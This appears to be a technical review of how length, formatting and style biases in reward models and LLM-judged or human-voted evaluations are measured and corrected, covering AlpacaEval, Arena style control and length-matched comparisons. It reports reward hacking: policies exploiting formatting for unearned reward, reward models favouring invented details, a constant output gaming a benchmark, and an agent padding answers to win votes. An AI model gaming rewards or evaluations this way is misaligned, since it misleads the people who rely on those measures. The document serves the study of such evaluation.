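The reward model preferred triple spaces between words in answers about political opinions. In the search data, these raised the reward by 0.41, equivalent to a 60% preference under the Bradley-Terry formula, while the judge preferred the triple-spaced version 3% of the time. More worryingly, on questions about invented events, the reward model favoured unsourced quotations attributed to officials. In a follow-up test, the rewriters added false but plausible details. This raised the reward by 2.52, equivalent to a 93% preference,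 but the judge preferred those versions only 16% of the time.

The rewriters held length roughly constant, so removing length bias would not remove these biases, and a policy under a length penalty could still gain reward by making things up. The biases also depend on the subject. Over a broad mix of prompts, the reward model favoured only bold text among seven format features, but on requests for how-to guides it strongly favoured lists as well, which a debiasing test on general prompts would have missed.

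The search can miss biases. It found them in only 7 of 20 topics, and it is much less likely to propose a feature that rarely appears in the sampled responses. Its results also depend on the judge, although few people would disagree with the judge about triple spaces.

### Training on the test

Training on the kind of edit that a test uses is the obvious way to game the test. Bharadwaj and colleagues used such training to reduce bias. They generated pairs in which one response exaggerated a feature such as length or jargon, labelled that response as worse, and fine-tuned a reward model on the pairs.

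After debiasing, the gap between how often the reward model chose exaggerated responses and how often people did roughly halved, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The rate at which the reward model disagreed with the human majority on individual pairs only fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The first measure can improve without the second, because a reward model can choose exaggerated responses as often as people do but on different pairs. If the same language model writes both the training pairs and the test pairs, a reward model might also learn to recognise that model's way of exaggerating, so a fairer test would use edits from a different source. *RewardExplainer* (2026) comes closer to this by using edits to find biases and build training data, then evaluating the fine-tuned reward models on separate benchmarks.

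A plain penalty on length can raise RM-Bench's hard score, since the wrong answer in a hard pair is usually longer. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) tested this by reweighting training data on length alone, as a control for a more selective reweighting method. The length-only control raised hard accuracy, but it lowered accuracy on easy pairs and on other preference data far more than the selective method did.

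A reward model can also look unbiased because it has become worse at judging responses. Zhang and colleagues trained one model after deleting every pair that contained bold text or lists, and another on the full data with a penalty for correlation between reward and formatting. In their editing test, the first model chose bold text 49.0% of the time and lists 52.5% of the time, close to the second model's 50.5% and 53.0%. But on a set of difficult chat comparisons, the first was right 64.4% of the time and the second 72.8%.

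Finally, a test covers only the features it edits. NCSOFT made OffsetBias by fine-tuning FsfairX on data meant to reduce several biases, including length bias. Its hard accuracy on RM-Bench is 50.2%, compared with 43.3% for FsfairX. But double rewriting suggested that the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and that the fine-tuning may have introduced a penalty for complexity. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, while the preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

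### Whether a policy will exploit the bias

An edit can show that a reward model rewards a feature, but not that a policy will learn to produce it. The policy has to produce the feature sometimes before training can reinforce it. Suppose the reference policy triple-spaces one response in a billion. With β at 0.1, a reward of 0.41 makes such responses about 60 times as common under the optimal policy, or one in 17 million. A training run that samples a few hundred thousand responses would probably never include one. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy acknowledge that, for this reason, a policy may not learn the biases they found.

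Length and formatting are different because policies already vary them all the time. *What to Edit Next* (2026) describes a system that suggests follow-up edits to images. Its reward model preferred a padded suggestion to the plain one in all ten test pairs, and training on that reward lengthened the average suggestion from 11.9 to 17.0 characters without adding content. Zhang and colleagues found that policies used more bold text and lists after training on their biased reward models. The increase was larger when the policy kept generating new responses for the reward model to score than when it learned from one fixed batch.

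Some evidence links higher reward model scores on edited pairs to better policies. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models with the policies other researchers had trained on them, and found a correlation of 0.55 between the reward models' RM-Bench scores and the policies' performance on maths, code and safety tasks. With so few models, the correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

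The result of an edit can also change during training, even though the reward model stays the same. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small policies and measured unearned reward, meaning reward that two stronger reward models did not support. At intervals they stripped the formatting from each policy's responses and rescored them to see how much of the unearned reward gained since the start of training came from formatting.

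For a Qwen policy with a Qwen reward model, the share was −20% after 100 steps, meaning that the reward model gave formatting less reward than the stronger models' judgments warranted. After 600 steps it was +35%. Best-of-N with the untrained policy showed no excess reward for formatting, even with 256 samples per prompt. An editing test on responses from the untrained policy, or from early in training, would have missed a bias in the reward model that the policy later exploited. The stronger models are an imperfect standard, since one of them is the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which favoured triple spaces and invented details.

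## Length-controlled win rates from language-model judges

A reward model can do well on fixed responses while the policy it trains still pads its answers, so researchers also test what the policy writes. Length-controlled win rates are a cheap way to do this. A language model judges the answers, and a regression corrects for the judge's bias toward long ones.

The best-known version is AlpacaEval's, described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). AlpacaEval is a set of 805 instructions that its developers chose to resemble the requests people sent to an early chatbot called Alpaca. For each instruction, the evaluated model and the baseline, a version of GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023, each write an answer. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, sees the two answers in random order and gives a probability that the evaluated model's is better. The raw win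 rate is the average of these probabilities.

AlpacaEval's developers did not correct for length at first because people had much the same bias. Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval* page, a copy of the project's documentation, reports that when one answer was more than 30 characters longer than the other, human raters preferred the longer one 64% of the time, and three of AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judges did so 65–68% of the time. It also reports that a rule that always picked the longer answer matched the majority of raters 62.2% of the time, slightly less often than an individual rater did (65.7%). The judge's bias became a problem when AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, because models could then exploit it in ways that, according to Dubois and colleagues, would probably not have worked on people.

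### The regression

Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model preferred) = logistic(model term + length coefficient × tanh(length difference / standard deviation) + instruction term)

Here logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula.

The model term is a single number for how much better or worse the evaluated model is than the baseline.

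The length difference is the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline's answer to the same instruction. Dividing by the standard deviation of these differences puts models on a common scale. The regression doesn't subtract the average difference, so zero still means equal length. The tanh function then maps the result to between −1 and 1, so extra length has less effect as the difference grows.

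The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. Dubois and colleagues estimate these difficulties once, from the whole leaderboard. They fit the remaining parameters separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores.

The controlled win rate is the average win probability across all instructions, computed with the length term set to zero. It is still 50% when the baseline is compared with itself, and swapping the two models turns a 40% win rate into 60%.

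Suppose the model term is −0.4, the length coefficient is 1 and there is no instruction term. If the model's answer to an instruction is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, and the predicted win rate is logistic(0.36), about 59%. Without the length term, the win rate is logistic(−0.4), about 40%, so the model is weaker than the baseline despite its higher uncorrected win rate. If the answer were two standard deviations longer than the baseline's, the uncorrected win rate would rise only to about 64%.

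The length coefficient comes from the model's own answers. If a model does better on the instructions where its answer is longer than the baseline's, its coefficient is positive, whatever the reason.

### Tests by the developers

Dubois and colleagues asked six models to answer either as concisely as possible or with as much detail as possible.

| Evaluated model | Raw, concise (%) | Raw, verbose (%) | Controlled, concise (%) | Controlled, verbose (%) |
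| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 12.8 | 15.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 6.8 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the gap between concise and verbose answers shrinks from 41 points to 10, and for Mixtral it nearly disappears. The other four rows are less impressive. The gap for the older GPT-4 falls only from 13.8 points to 12.2, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it grows from 5.4 to 6.2. The paper's headline figure, a drop in normalised standard deviation from 25% to 10%, looks better partly because it is a relative measure and the weaker models' controlled win rates are about twice their raw rates.

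Some of the remaining gap may be deserved, since a model told to be concise can leave out something the reader needed.

Controlling for length also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. Across the 38 models that both covered, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement was not quite statistically significant (bootstrap p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena is also an imperfect standard for judging length debiasing, because its voters tend to prefer longer answers too.

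The biggest changes in the ranking are consistent with some developers having exploited length. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters against the baseline's 2,049, rose from a 15.8% win rate to 30.2% and climbed 20 places. A Mistral model trained with DPO and run with best-of-16 averaged 2,616 characters. Its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, and it dropped eight places.

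In the last test, an attack on the metric, Dubois and colleagues kept the GPT-4 answers that were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut the rest to a few characters. The truncated answers lost, and the raw win rate was 3.7%. Because nearly all the losses were on very short answers, a plain regression attributed them to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. The published version therefore adds a weak penalty on the length coefficient, so that the regression attributes bad results to the model term first. The penalty lowered the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

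Simpler corrections did worse than the length-controlled win rate on most measures. One averages two win rates, one from instructions where the model's answer is longer and one from instructions where it is shorter. The same attack raised that score by 40.8 points. Another divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. This limited the attacker's gain to 3.6 points, but the score depended more on how verbose the model was told to be and agreed slightly less with Chatbot Arena.

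### Use in 2026

AlpacaEval is out of date as a ranking of the best models. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* dates the latest official leaderboard to 27 December 2024, and it includes none of the frontier models of 2026. But researchers still use AlpacaEval to compare training methods on smaller models. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) and *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) both report the length-controlled win rate alongside the raw one. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) justifies the length-controlled rate by its correlation with Chatbot Arena, but that correlation was measured on models from early 2024 and before.

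Other tests now use the regression too. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) applies it to translations and recommends about 400 items per comparison. Its controlled and raw win rates differ by only 1–2 points, as expected given that the source text largely determines how long a translation should be. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses the length control built into a newer version of Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts.

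A debiasing method that beats another by one point of length-controlled win rate may not be better. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had three newer judges compare ten models with the AlpacaEval baseline, ten times each with identical settings. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same two answers twice, its verdict changed 5.3% of the time. Those changes mostly averaged out over 805 instructions. But depending on the judge, two to four of the nine neighbouring pairs in the ranking were still too close to separate statistically, mainly because 805 instructions is a small sample. These were raw win rates, but length-controlled rates are computed from the same verdicts on the same instructions.

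Ayyagari also compared two ways of controlling for length. One was a simpler logistic regression than AlpacaEval's, and the other counted only instructions where the model's answer was within 25% of the baseline's length. They sometimes ranked models differently. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a higher win rate than the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers close to the baseline's length, but with the regression, Flash was ahead, 86.3% to 85.4%. All three judges gave Qwen3-235B a higher raw win rate than Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were 43% shorter. After controlling for length, which of the two had the higher win rate depended on the judge and the method.

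But length control doesn't always change the result. All three judges preferred Qwen3-Next-80B to the larger Qwen3-235B, and although Qwen3-Next-80B's answers were longer, it stayed ahead under both methods.

The project's documentation, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, seems about right in recommending AlpacaEval for quick checks during development and advising against using it to decide whether to release a model.

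### What the regression assumes

Dubois and colleagues treat length as an unwanted mediator, meaning that the choice of model affects the verdict partly through the length of the answers, and they want to remove that effect. They acknowledge that this only makes sense for comparing models as if their answers were equally long. Removing the effect also removes any credit for useful extra content.

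The regression can also attribute an effect of quality to length. For example, suppose the judge ignores length. On half the instructions, the evaluated model answers well, writes as much as the baseline and wins 80% of the time. On the other half, it answers poorly, writes much less and wins 20%. Its raw win rate is 50%. A regression with no instruction term and no penalty on the length coefficient would attribute the whole difference to length and report 80%. The AlpacaEval regression has both safeguards, so its error would be smaller, but it can't reliably separate losses caused by brevity from losses where the model wrote little because it didn't know the answer.

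It also assumes that length has the same effect on every instruction, since each model gets one length coefficient for both a travel plan request and a yes-or-no question. Because tanh always increases, the effect has to run in one direction, with no point at which an answer becomes too long.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo answer the AlpacaEval instructions within set word ranges and compared those answers with its ordinary ones, which averaged 364 words.

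| Average length in words | Raw win rate (%) | Controlled win rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 146 | 20.7 | 43.8 |
| 355 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
| 541 | 62.6 | 51.0 |
| 708 | 71.2 | 54.3 |
| 913 | 67.0 | 36.2 |

The same model wrote everything, so with ideal length control the win rate would stay near 50% except where the word range itself made the answers worse. Up to about 700 words, the regression works well, and the controlled rate moves by 10 points while the raw rate moves by 50. At 913 words the regression fails, and the controlled rate falls by 18 points while the raw rate falls by 4.

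A likely cause is a lack of overlap in length between the model's answers and the baseline's. To estimate what would happen at equal length, the regression needs some answers that are about as long as the baseline's. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval never checks whether a model has produced any, and suggests prompting the model for shorter or longer answers when it hasn't. The tanh makes the problem worse. If every answer is between two and three standard deviations longer than the baseline's, the length feature only varies between 0.96 and 0.995. It is then almost constant, like the model term, so the regression can barely separate the effect of length from that of the model and could correct for length far too much or far too little.

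Controlling for length leaves the judge's other biases in place, including any preference for lists, confident claims or its own style of writing. Dubois and colleagues tried Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges and got the same ranking of five models. This is reassuring, although the five were far apart in ability. They note that other features could be added to the regression in the same way, and style control later applied this approach to human votes. Even with these controls, a high score doesn't guarantee that answers have any content. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% for a constant output unrelated to the instructions.

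### Picking the length that scores best

A simple change to the prompt can move a length-controlled win rate. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), researchers at Meta and New York University trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to obey word limits, then reran AlpacaEval, changing only the limit in the prompt. The controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. The original Llama model scores about 23%, and Mistral Medium, a stronger model, scores close to 29%.

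A higher length-controlled win rate does not by itself show that debiasing worked. Debiasing methods nearly always change how much a policy writes, so a gain of a few points could come from better answers or from a length at which the regression gives higher scores. Researchers could easily check this by prompting the undebiased policy to write at several lengths and comparing its best controlled win rate with that of the debiased policy.

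The same paper shows that the size of the length correction can determine which training method scores higher. For the Llama 3 base model, training with word limits instead of ordinary DPO lowered the raw win rate from 7.8% to 7.2% but raised the controlled rate from 13.9% to 15.7%, as average length fell from 188 to 158 words. For a Llama 2 chat model, the raw rate rose from 12.6% to 12.9%, while the controlled rate fell from 23.3% to 20.5% and answers grew from 218 to 242 words. In both cases, the controlled rate reverses the raw ranking and places the method with shorter answers first. That ranking may well be correct, but a correction that was too strong would also produce it.

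The researchers think no correction can fix this, because many requests have no right length. Someone who asks for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff might want two sentences or several pages. Their version of AlpacaEval therefore adds a word limit to each instruction. The limit is the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, which is also the baseline. An answer over the limit loses automatically, and the judge compares the others with the baseline without seeing the limit.

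A policy can't gain by exceeding the limit, though it may still gain by padding up to it. The bigger drawback is that the score also depends on how well the model obeys the limit, which is useful to know but isn't what a debiasing study is trying to measure. GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit on 49% of instructions and won 29% of its comparisons, while Llama 3 70B broke it on 10% and won 38.5%, a higher win rate than GPT-4o's.

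### References of matched length

Hu and colleagues asked why judges prefer long answers. They propose that the quality a judge perceives is the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability covers things like correctness, consistency and politeness, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure by its conditional entropy, and it usually grows with length.

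The sum is an assumption, but the paper tests it by changing one part at a time. Repeating GPT-4's answer three times in a row tripled its length without adding information, and the repeated version lost to the single copy more than half the time. Answers with about the normal amount of information but biased, illogical or irrelevant content also lost. When only the amount of information changed, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

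So the judge seems to reward the extra information that usually comes with length rather than length itself. This makes it harder to call length an unwanted mediator, because some of that information is what the user asked for. We can't use entropy to tell how much, because it measures the amount of information in an answer and not whether the user needed it.

Their alternative to regression, AdapAlpaca, removes the length difference before judging. They had GPT-4 Turbo write five reference answers to each instruction, one in each 200-word range from 0–200 up to 800–1,000. The judge then compares a model's answer with the reference from the same range. Twenty-five people who work on or with language models made the same comparisons, both with these references and with AlpacaEval's original baseline. In the table below, "thorough" answers came from a prompt that asked for detail, relevance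 and logic together.

| Model and type of answer | People, original baseline (%) | Controlled win rate (%) | People, matched references (%) | Judge, matched references (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 10.8 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 61.6 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, thorough | 66.7 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
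| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 46.1 | 38.6 | 42.0 | 43.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, thorough | 53.5 | 42.6 | 51.6 | 50.9 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 9.2 | 31.0 | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 45.5 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 38.9 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, thorough | 46.6 | 40.6 | 43.2 | 44.0 |

Hu and colleagues compare the length-controlled win rate with the win rate from human votes, measured against the original baseline. They find gaps of up to 24 points and conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable. I don't think this comparison is fair, because the voters saw answers of different lengths, whereas the regression estimates the win rate at equal length. The two figures should differ if people care about length at all.

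The human votes with matched references are a better standard, but by that standard the controlled rate is still 6 to 22 points too high for every set of concise answers and 1 to 10 points too low for every set of longer ones. The regression seems to overcorrect in both directions. If so, it would overrate a debiasing method that cuts useful content, the failure a quality measure most needs to catch. With matched references, the judge came within 1.2 points of the human figure in all nine rows.

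Part of the error on concise answers may come from the matching, though. The shortest range covers 0 to 200 words and its references average 146, so a 40-word answer is still compared with a much longer one. This could explain why matching made so little difference to people's votes on the concise answers from Llama and Qwen.

AdapAlpaca can also estimate how much of a training method's apparent gain is due to length. Hu and colleagues applied it to Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO, which lengthened the average answer by about 80 words.

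| Model size | Gain from DPO, AlpacaEval (points) | Gain from DPO, matched references (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| 13B | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| 70B | 8.3 | 7.0 |

Matching the references removed between a sixth and a third of the gain, so longer answers did not account for most of it.

A policy can still exploit length-matched references. GPT-4's 913-word answers did worse against the original baseline than its 708-word answers, so a policy that writes 900 words faces a weaker reference than one that writes 700. And if a policy answers a yes-or-no question with an essay, AdapAlpaca compares it with another essay, so the policy isn't penalized for the excess length.

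## Human votes adjusted statistically for length and formatting

Length-controlled win rates reflect a judge model's preferences. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) instead collects people's votes and applies a similar regression to those votes.

A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names after the vote.

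Arena then fits the Bradley-Terry formula to all the votes, estimating one strength for each model instead of a score for each response. It rescales the strengths so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning and a 100-point lead means a 64% win rate. Two models that were never compared directly still get comparable scores if they were compared with the same other models.

### Style control

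*Does style matter?*, an August 2024 post by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, introduced style control. This method adds four features of the answers to the regression: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold phrases and list items.

P(A beats B) = logistic(strength of A − strength of B + sum of coefficient × z over the four features)

For each feature, z compares the two answers:

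z = (feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

The division makes the difference relative to the answers' lengths. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 20 tokens, as do answers of 40 and 20, but z is 0.02 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second. AlpacaEval's length term would treat the two pairs alike. LMSYS then standardises each z over all the votes so that the coefficients are comparable.

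The formula gives 10 bold phrases the same z as 50 when the other answer has no bold text, so a model that already uses some bold text can add more without a larger correction.

The regression estimates the strengths and the style coefficients together. AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each evaluated model, but style control fits one set for all models. LMSYS reported these coefficients:

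| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

A length coefficient of 0.249 means that if two models are equally strong and their formatting is the same, an answer one standard deviation longer (in z) wins 56% of the time. This is equivalent to a lead of about 43 points on Arena's scale. Length matters far more than formatting here, but the formatting coefficients are two to four times larger when the regression leaves length out. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so without length, the regression attributes some of its effect to lists.

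The choice of features also affects the ranking. Several models could share a rank, and four of the six models below started tied for sixth place.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
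| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell behind most of the leading ones. This fits the suspicion that style had inflated their scores, although the votes alone can't confirm it.

### Tone, emoji and vocabulary

By 2025, newer models on the site seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones. That April, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji count and tone to the regression (*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*). They used the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash to assign each chatbot's side of a conversation to one of five tones.

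| Feature | Coefficient |
| --- | --- |
| Length | 0.238 |
| Headers | 0.029 |
| Lists | 0.020 |
| Bold | 0.014 |
| Emoji | −0.004 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 |

With all these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7, which has a more subdued style, rose. Those shifts partly reflect length and formatting, so the coefficients are clearer evidence that the original style control missed something. They show an association with tone, but hardly any with emoji, after the regression accounts for the first four features.

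Tone isn't always a spurious feature, however. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. As Chen and colleagues suggest, this is probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them and like the result.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. They measured vocabulary variety as the average share of distinct words in a sliding 50-token window, which was almost unrelated to an answer's length. In a regression with 12 other features, an increase of one standard deviation in variety was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning, compared with 11.0% for bold text and 8.3% for length. They caution that varied vocabulary may partly reflect precise, topic-specific terms, which a reader could reasonably value.

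Adding length and language to the regression changed the ranking a lot. When the regression controlled for formatting alone, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 19 places and GPT-5.3 rose 18. When it also controlled for length and language, gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

### Loading time

SEAL Showdown, a ranking by the data company Scale AI, adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes how users of the company's chat app occasionally compare the model they are talking to with a randomly chosen opponent. The ranking's regression includes the plain differences in tokens, Markdown elements and loading time, plus a term for any advantage the model already in the conversation has.

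Length was strongly associated with the votes. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models, dropped from first to fourth after the length adjustment.

Users also tended to favour the slower answer. Scale AI suggests that people may take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought, but acknowledges that something unmeasured could explain the pattern. For example, the slower answers may have been better. Extended thinking takes time, and Claude models did better on harder prompts with it than without it. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh, and may have removed some credit for better answers.

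### Practice in 2026

Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, as Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *RSI Arena*. The full leaderboard history that Arena released in 2026 includes versions with and without style control for text, vision, search and document tasks.

An adjustment that suits one kind of task may not suit another. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the search ranking returned to the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula by default in August 2025 because style affected votes differently in search. In May 2026, Arena added corrections for two biases unrelated to style. It had begun turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through, and found that voters in these favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier answers.

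Outsiders can check much of this work. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* is the code behind the rankings, and LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations with votes and the counts needed for style control, so anyone can refit the regression with other features.

Compar:IA also turns style control on by default. On its live leaderboard in July 2026, this moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Scale's *SEAL Showdown Methodology* page still refers readers to its technical report. Scale Labs has since added 2026 models such as GPT-5.5 to the ranking.

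### Style and quality in the same votes

Style isn't randomized in these votes, so a model that writes longer answers may also write better ones. The regression has to separate the effect of length on votes from the effect of quality.

Giving each model its own strength in the regression helps separate a preference for length from a preference for the models that write more. The length coefficient then comes mainly from differences in length among each model's own answers. If each model's answers were always the same length, the regression could barely distinguish the two preferences. In the Compar:IA data, when the regression left out model strengths, one standard deviation more bold text went with 29.1% higher odds of winning. Adding model strengths reduced this to 11.0%.

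But a model's longer answers can still be its better ones, as in AlpacaEval's regression. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which could both improve and lengthen an answer. All models share one length coefficient, so if it captures some of the effect of quality, the adjustment lowers the score of every model that writes long answers.

A single coefficient for all prompts is too simple here as well. Zilinskas and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 63.7% higher odds of winning on politics and government prompts, but only 15.0% higher odds on education prompts. For translation, the estimate was negative but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The association was also about four times as strong in votes cast after one exchange as in votes cast after several. Some users may rely less on formatting once they have seen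 more of a model's work, but users choose whether to continue, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways.

They also tested whether the controls brought the ranking closer to models' performance on benchmarks that don't use votes. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the rank correlation across 38 models was 0.717 with no control, 0.703 with control for formatting and 0.635 with control for all features. Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks they used, although none of the drops was clearly larger than chance would produce. These benchmarks don't cover everything people want from a chatbot, so a lower correlation doesn't prove that the control made the ranking worse, but it weakens the assumption that removing style leaves a purer measure of ability.

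An experiment that randomly changed the formatting of otherwise identical answers would distinguish between the two explanations for formatting. LMSYS planned randomised trials in 2024, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment two years later.

### What votes can show about a training change

Public rankings compare whole models, which usually differ in size, data and many training steps. If a new version rises after style control, a debiasing method may have helped, but so may any other change its developers made.

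The experiment by Huang, Wang and colleagues comes closer to testing a single round of training. Ten AI agents each trained a chat model from the same NVIDIA base model, and visitors to a voting site compared the results. The agents then received the votes on their own models and had three more days to improve them. NVIDIA's own chat version, NVIDIA Instruct, took part in both rounds unchanged, so each model's gap to it can be compared across rounds. Three of the ten show how much the adjustment matters:

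| Agent that trained the model | Median answer, before and after (tokens) | Change in gap, no control (points) | Change in gap, style control (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step 5 Preview | 326 → 322 | +91 | +98 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61 → 508 | +305 | +172 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 519 → 305 | −72 | +6 |

A positive number means the model gained on NVIDIA Instruct. The two methods agreed when answer length hardly changed. For the DeepSeek-trained model, style control removed over two fifths of the gain. Some of the removed gain may have been deserved, since a fifth of the model's original answers were under 150 characters and many of those were probably incomplete.

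After the extra training, the Astra-trained model gave much shorter answers, like a typical debiased model. Its rank fell in the raw votes but stayed about the same after style control. Either the shorter answers were as good and voters preferred longer ones, or the answers had lost something useful and style control hid the loss.

A regression on votes can't determine how much of the length coefficient is bias and how much reflects useful content. Suppose a debiased policy writes answers one standard deviation shorter than the original policy's and wins 45% of the votes against it. With a length coefficient of 0.25, style control raises this to 51%, which suggests that debiasing slightly improved the policy. But if only 0.10 of the coefficient is bias, the right figure is 47.5%, and debiasing has made the policy worse. This ambiguity is one reason to collect human judgments on pairs of nearly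 equal length instead.

In small experiments, the coefficients are also uncertain. Huang, Wang and colleagues estimated theirs from 795 votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second. The length coefficient was 0.17 in the first round, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.37, and 0.39 in the second. The coefficient for bold text fell from 0.22 to about zero. The ratings were uncertain too. NVIDIA Instruct's first-round interval was 990 to 1,200, so the changes for the Astra-trained model could easily be noise.

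Developers can also train models to win votes. One agent in the experiment concluded that length was "the only lever" and changed its system prompt and training answers to encourage longer responses. Style control reduces the reward for longer responses, but not for exploiting features it doesn't adjust for.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) allows developers to test several unreleased variants anonymously, typically with at least 1,000 votes each, and to see the results privately. Developers could use this to compare the same model with and without a debiasing step, which would be much better evidence of whether the step worked than a public ranking. They could also use it to pick the variant whose tone or vocabulary voters like. Arena marks scores from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. This guards against differences between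 the tested and released models, which the blogger Simon Willison described with Llama 4. However, the new voters may well share the earlier voters' tastes.

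## Human judgments on pairs of equal length

Showing people two answers of nearly the same length, one from the debiased policy and one from the original, is a more direct test than adjusting votes for length. If they prefer the debiased policy's answers, length can't be the reason, and nobody has to estimate a length coefficient.

Comparing answers of equal length shows which policy writes the better answer at a given length, but not whether the debiased policy's shorter answers serve readers better. Suppose the debiased policy makes the same points in 150 tokens that the original policy made in 300. Most readers would call that an improvement, but a test restricted to length-matched pairs would not measure it. To do so, researchers also have to compare the two policies' ordinary answers, without matching them for length.

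### The design

The prompts should not appear in the training data of either policy or the reward model. The two policies should share a starting model, training data and amount of training, so that they differ only in the debiasing method.

Researchers should choose the length tolerance, say 10% of the longer answer, before anyone votes. Otherwise they could try several tolerances and report the most favorable result. They should also report the average length difference among the pairs they keep. If the debiased policy's answer is 9% shorter in nearly every pair, all the pairs fall within the tolerance but length still differs systematically.

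Raters shouldn't know which policy wrote which answer, and the two answers should appear in random order. Raters also need the option of a tie. If they have to choose between two equally good answers, they may decide by a remaining difference in style, such as bold text. Researchers should report the number of ties, because 30 wins, 20 losses and 50 ties is a much weaker result than 60 wins and 40 losses, even though the debiased policy wins 60% of the decided pairs in both cases.

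Finally, more than one person should judge at least some of the pairs, so that researchers can report how often raters agree.

### Matching by selection or by instruction

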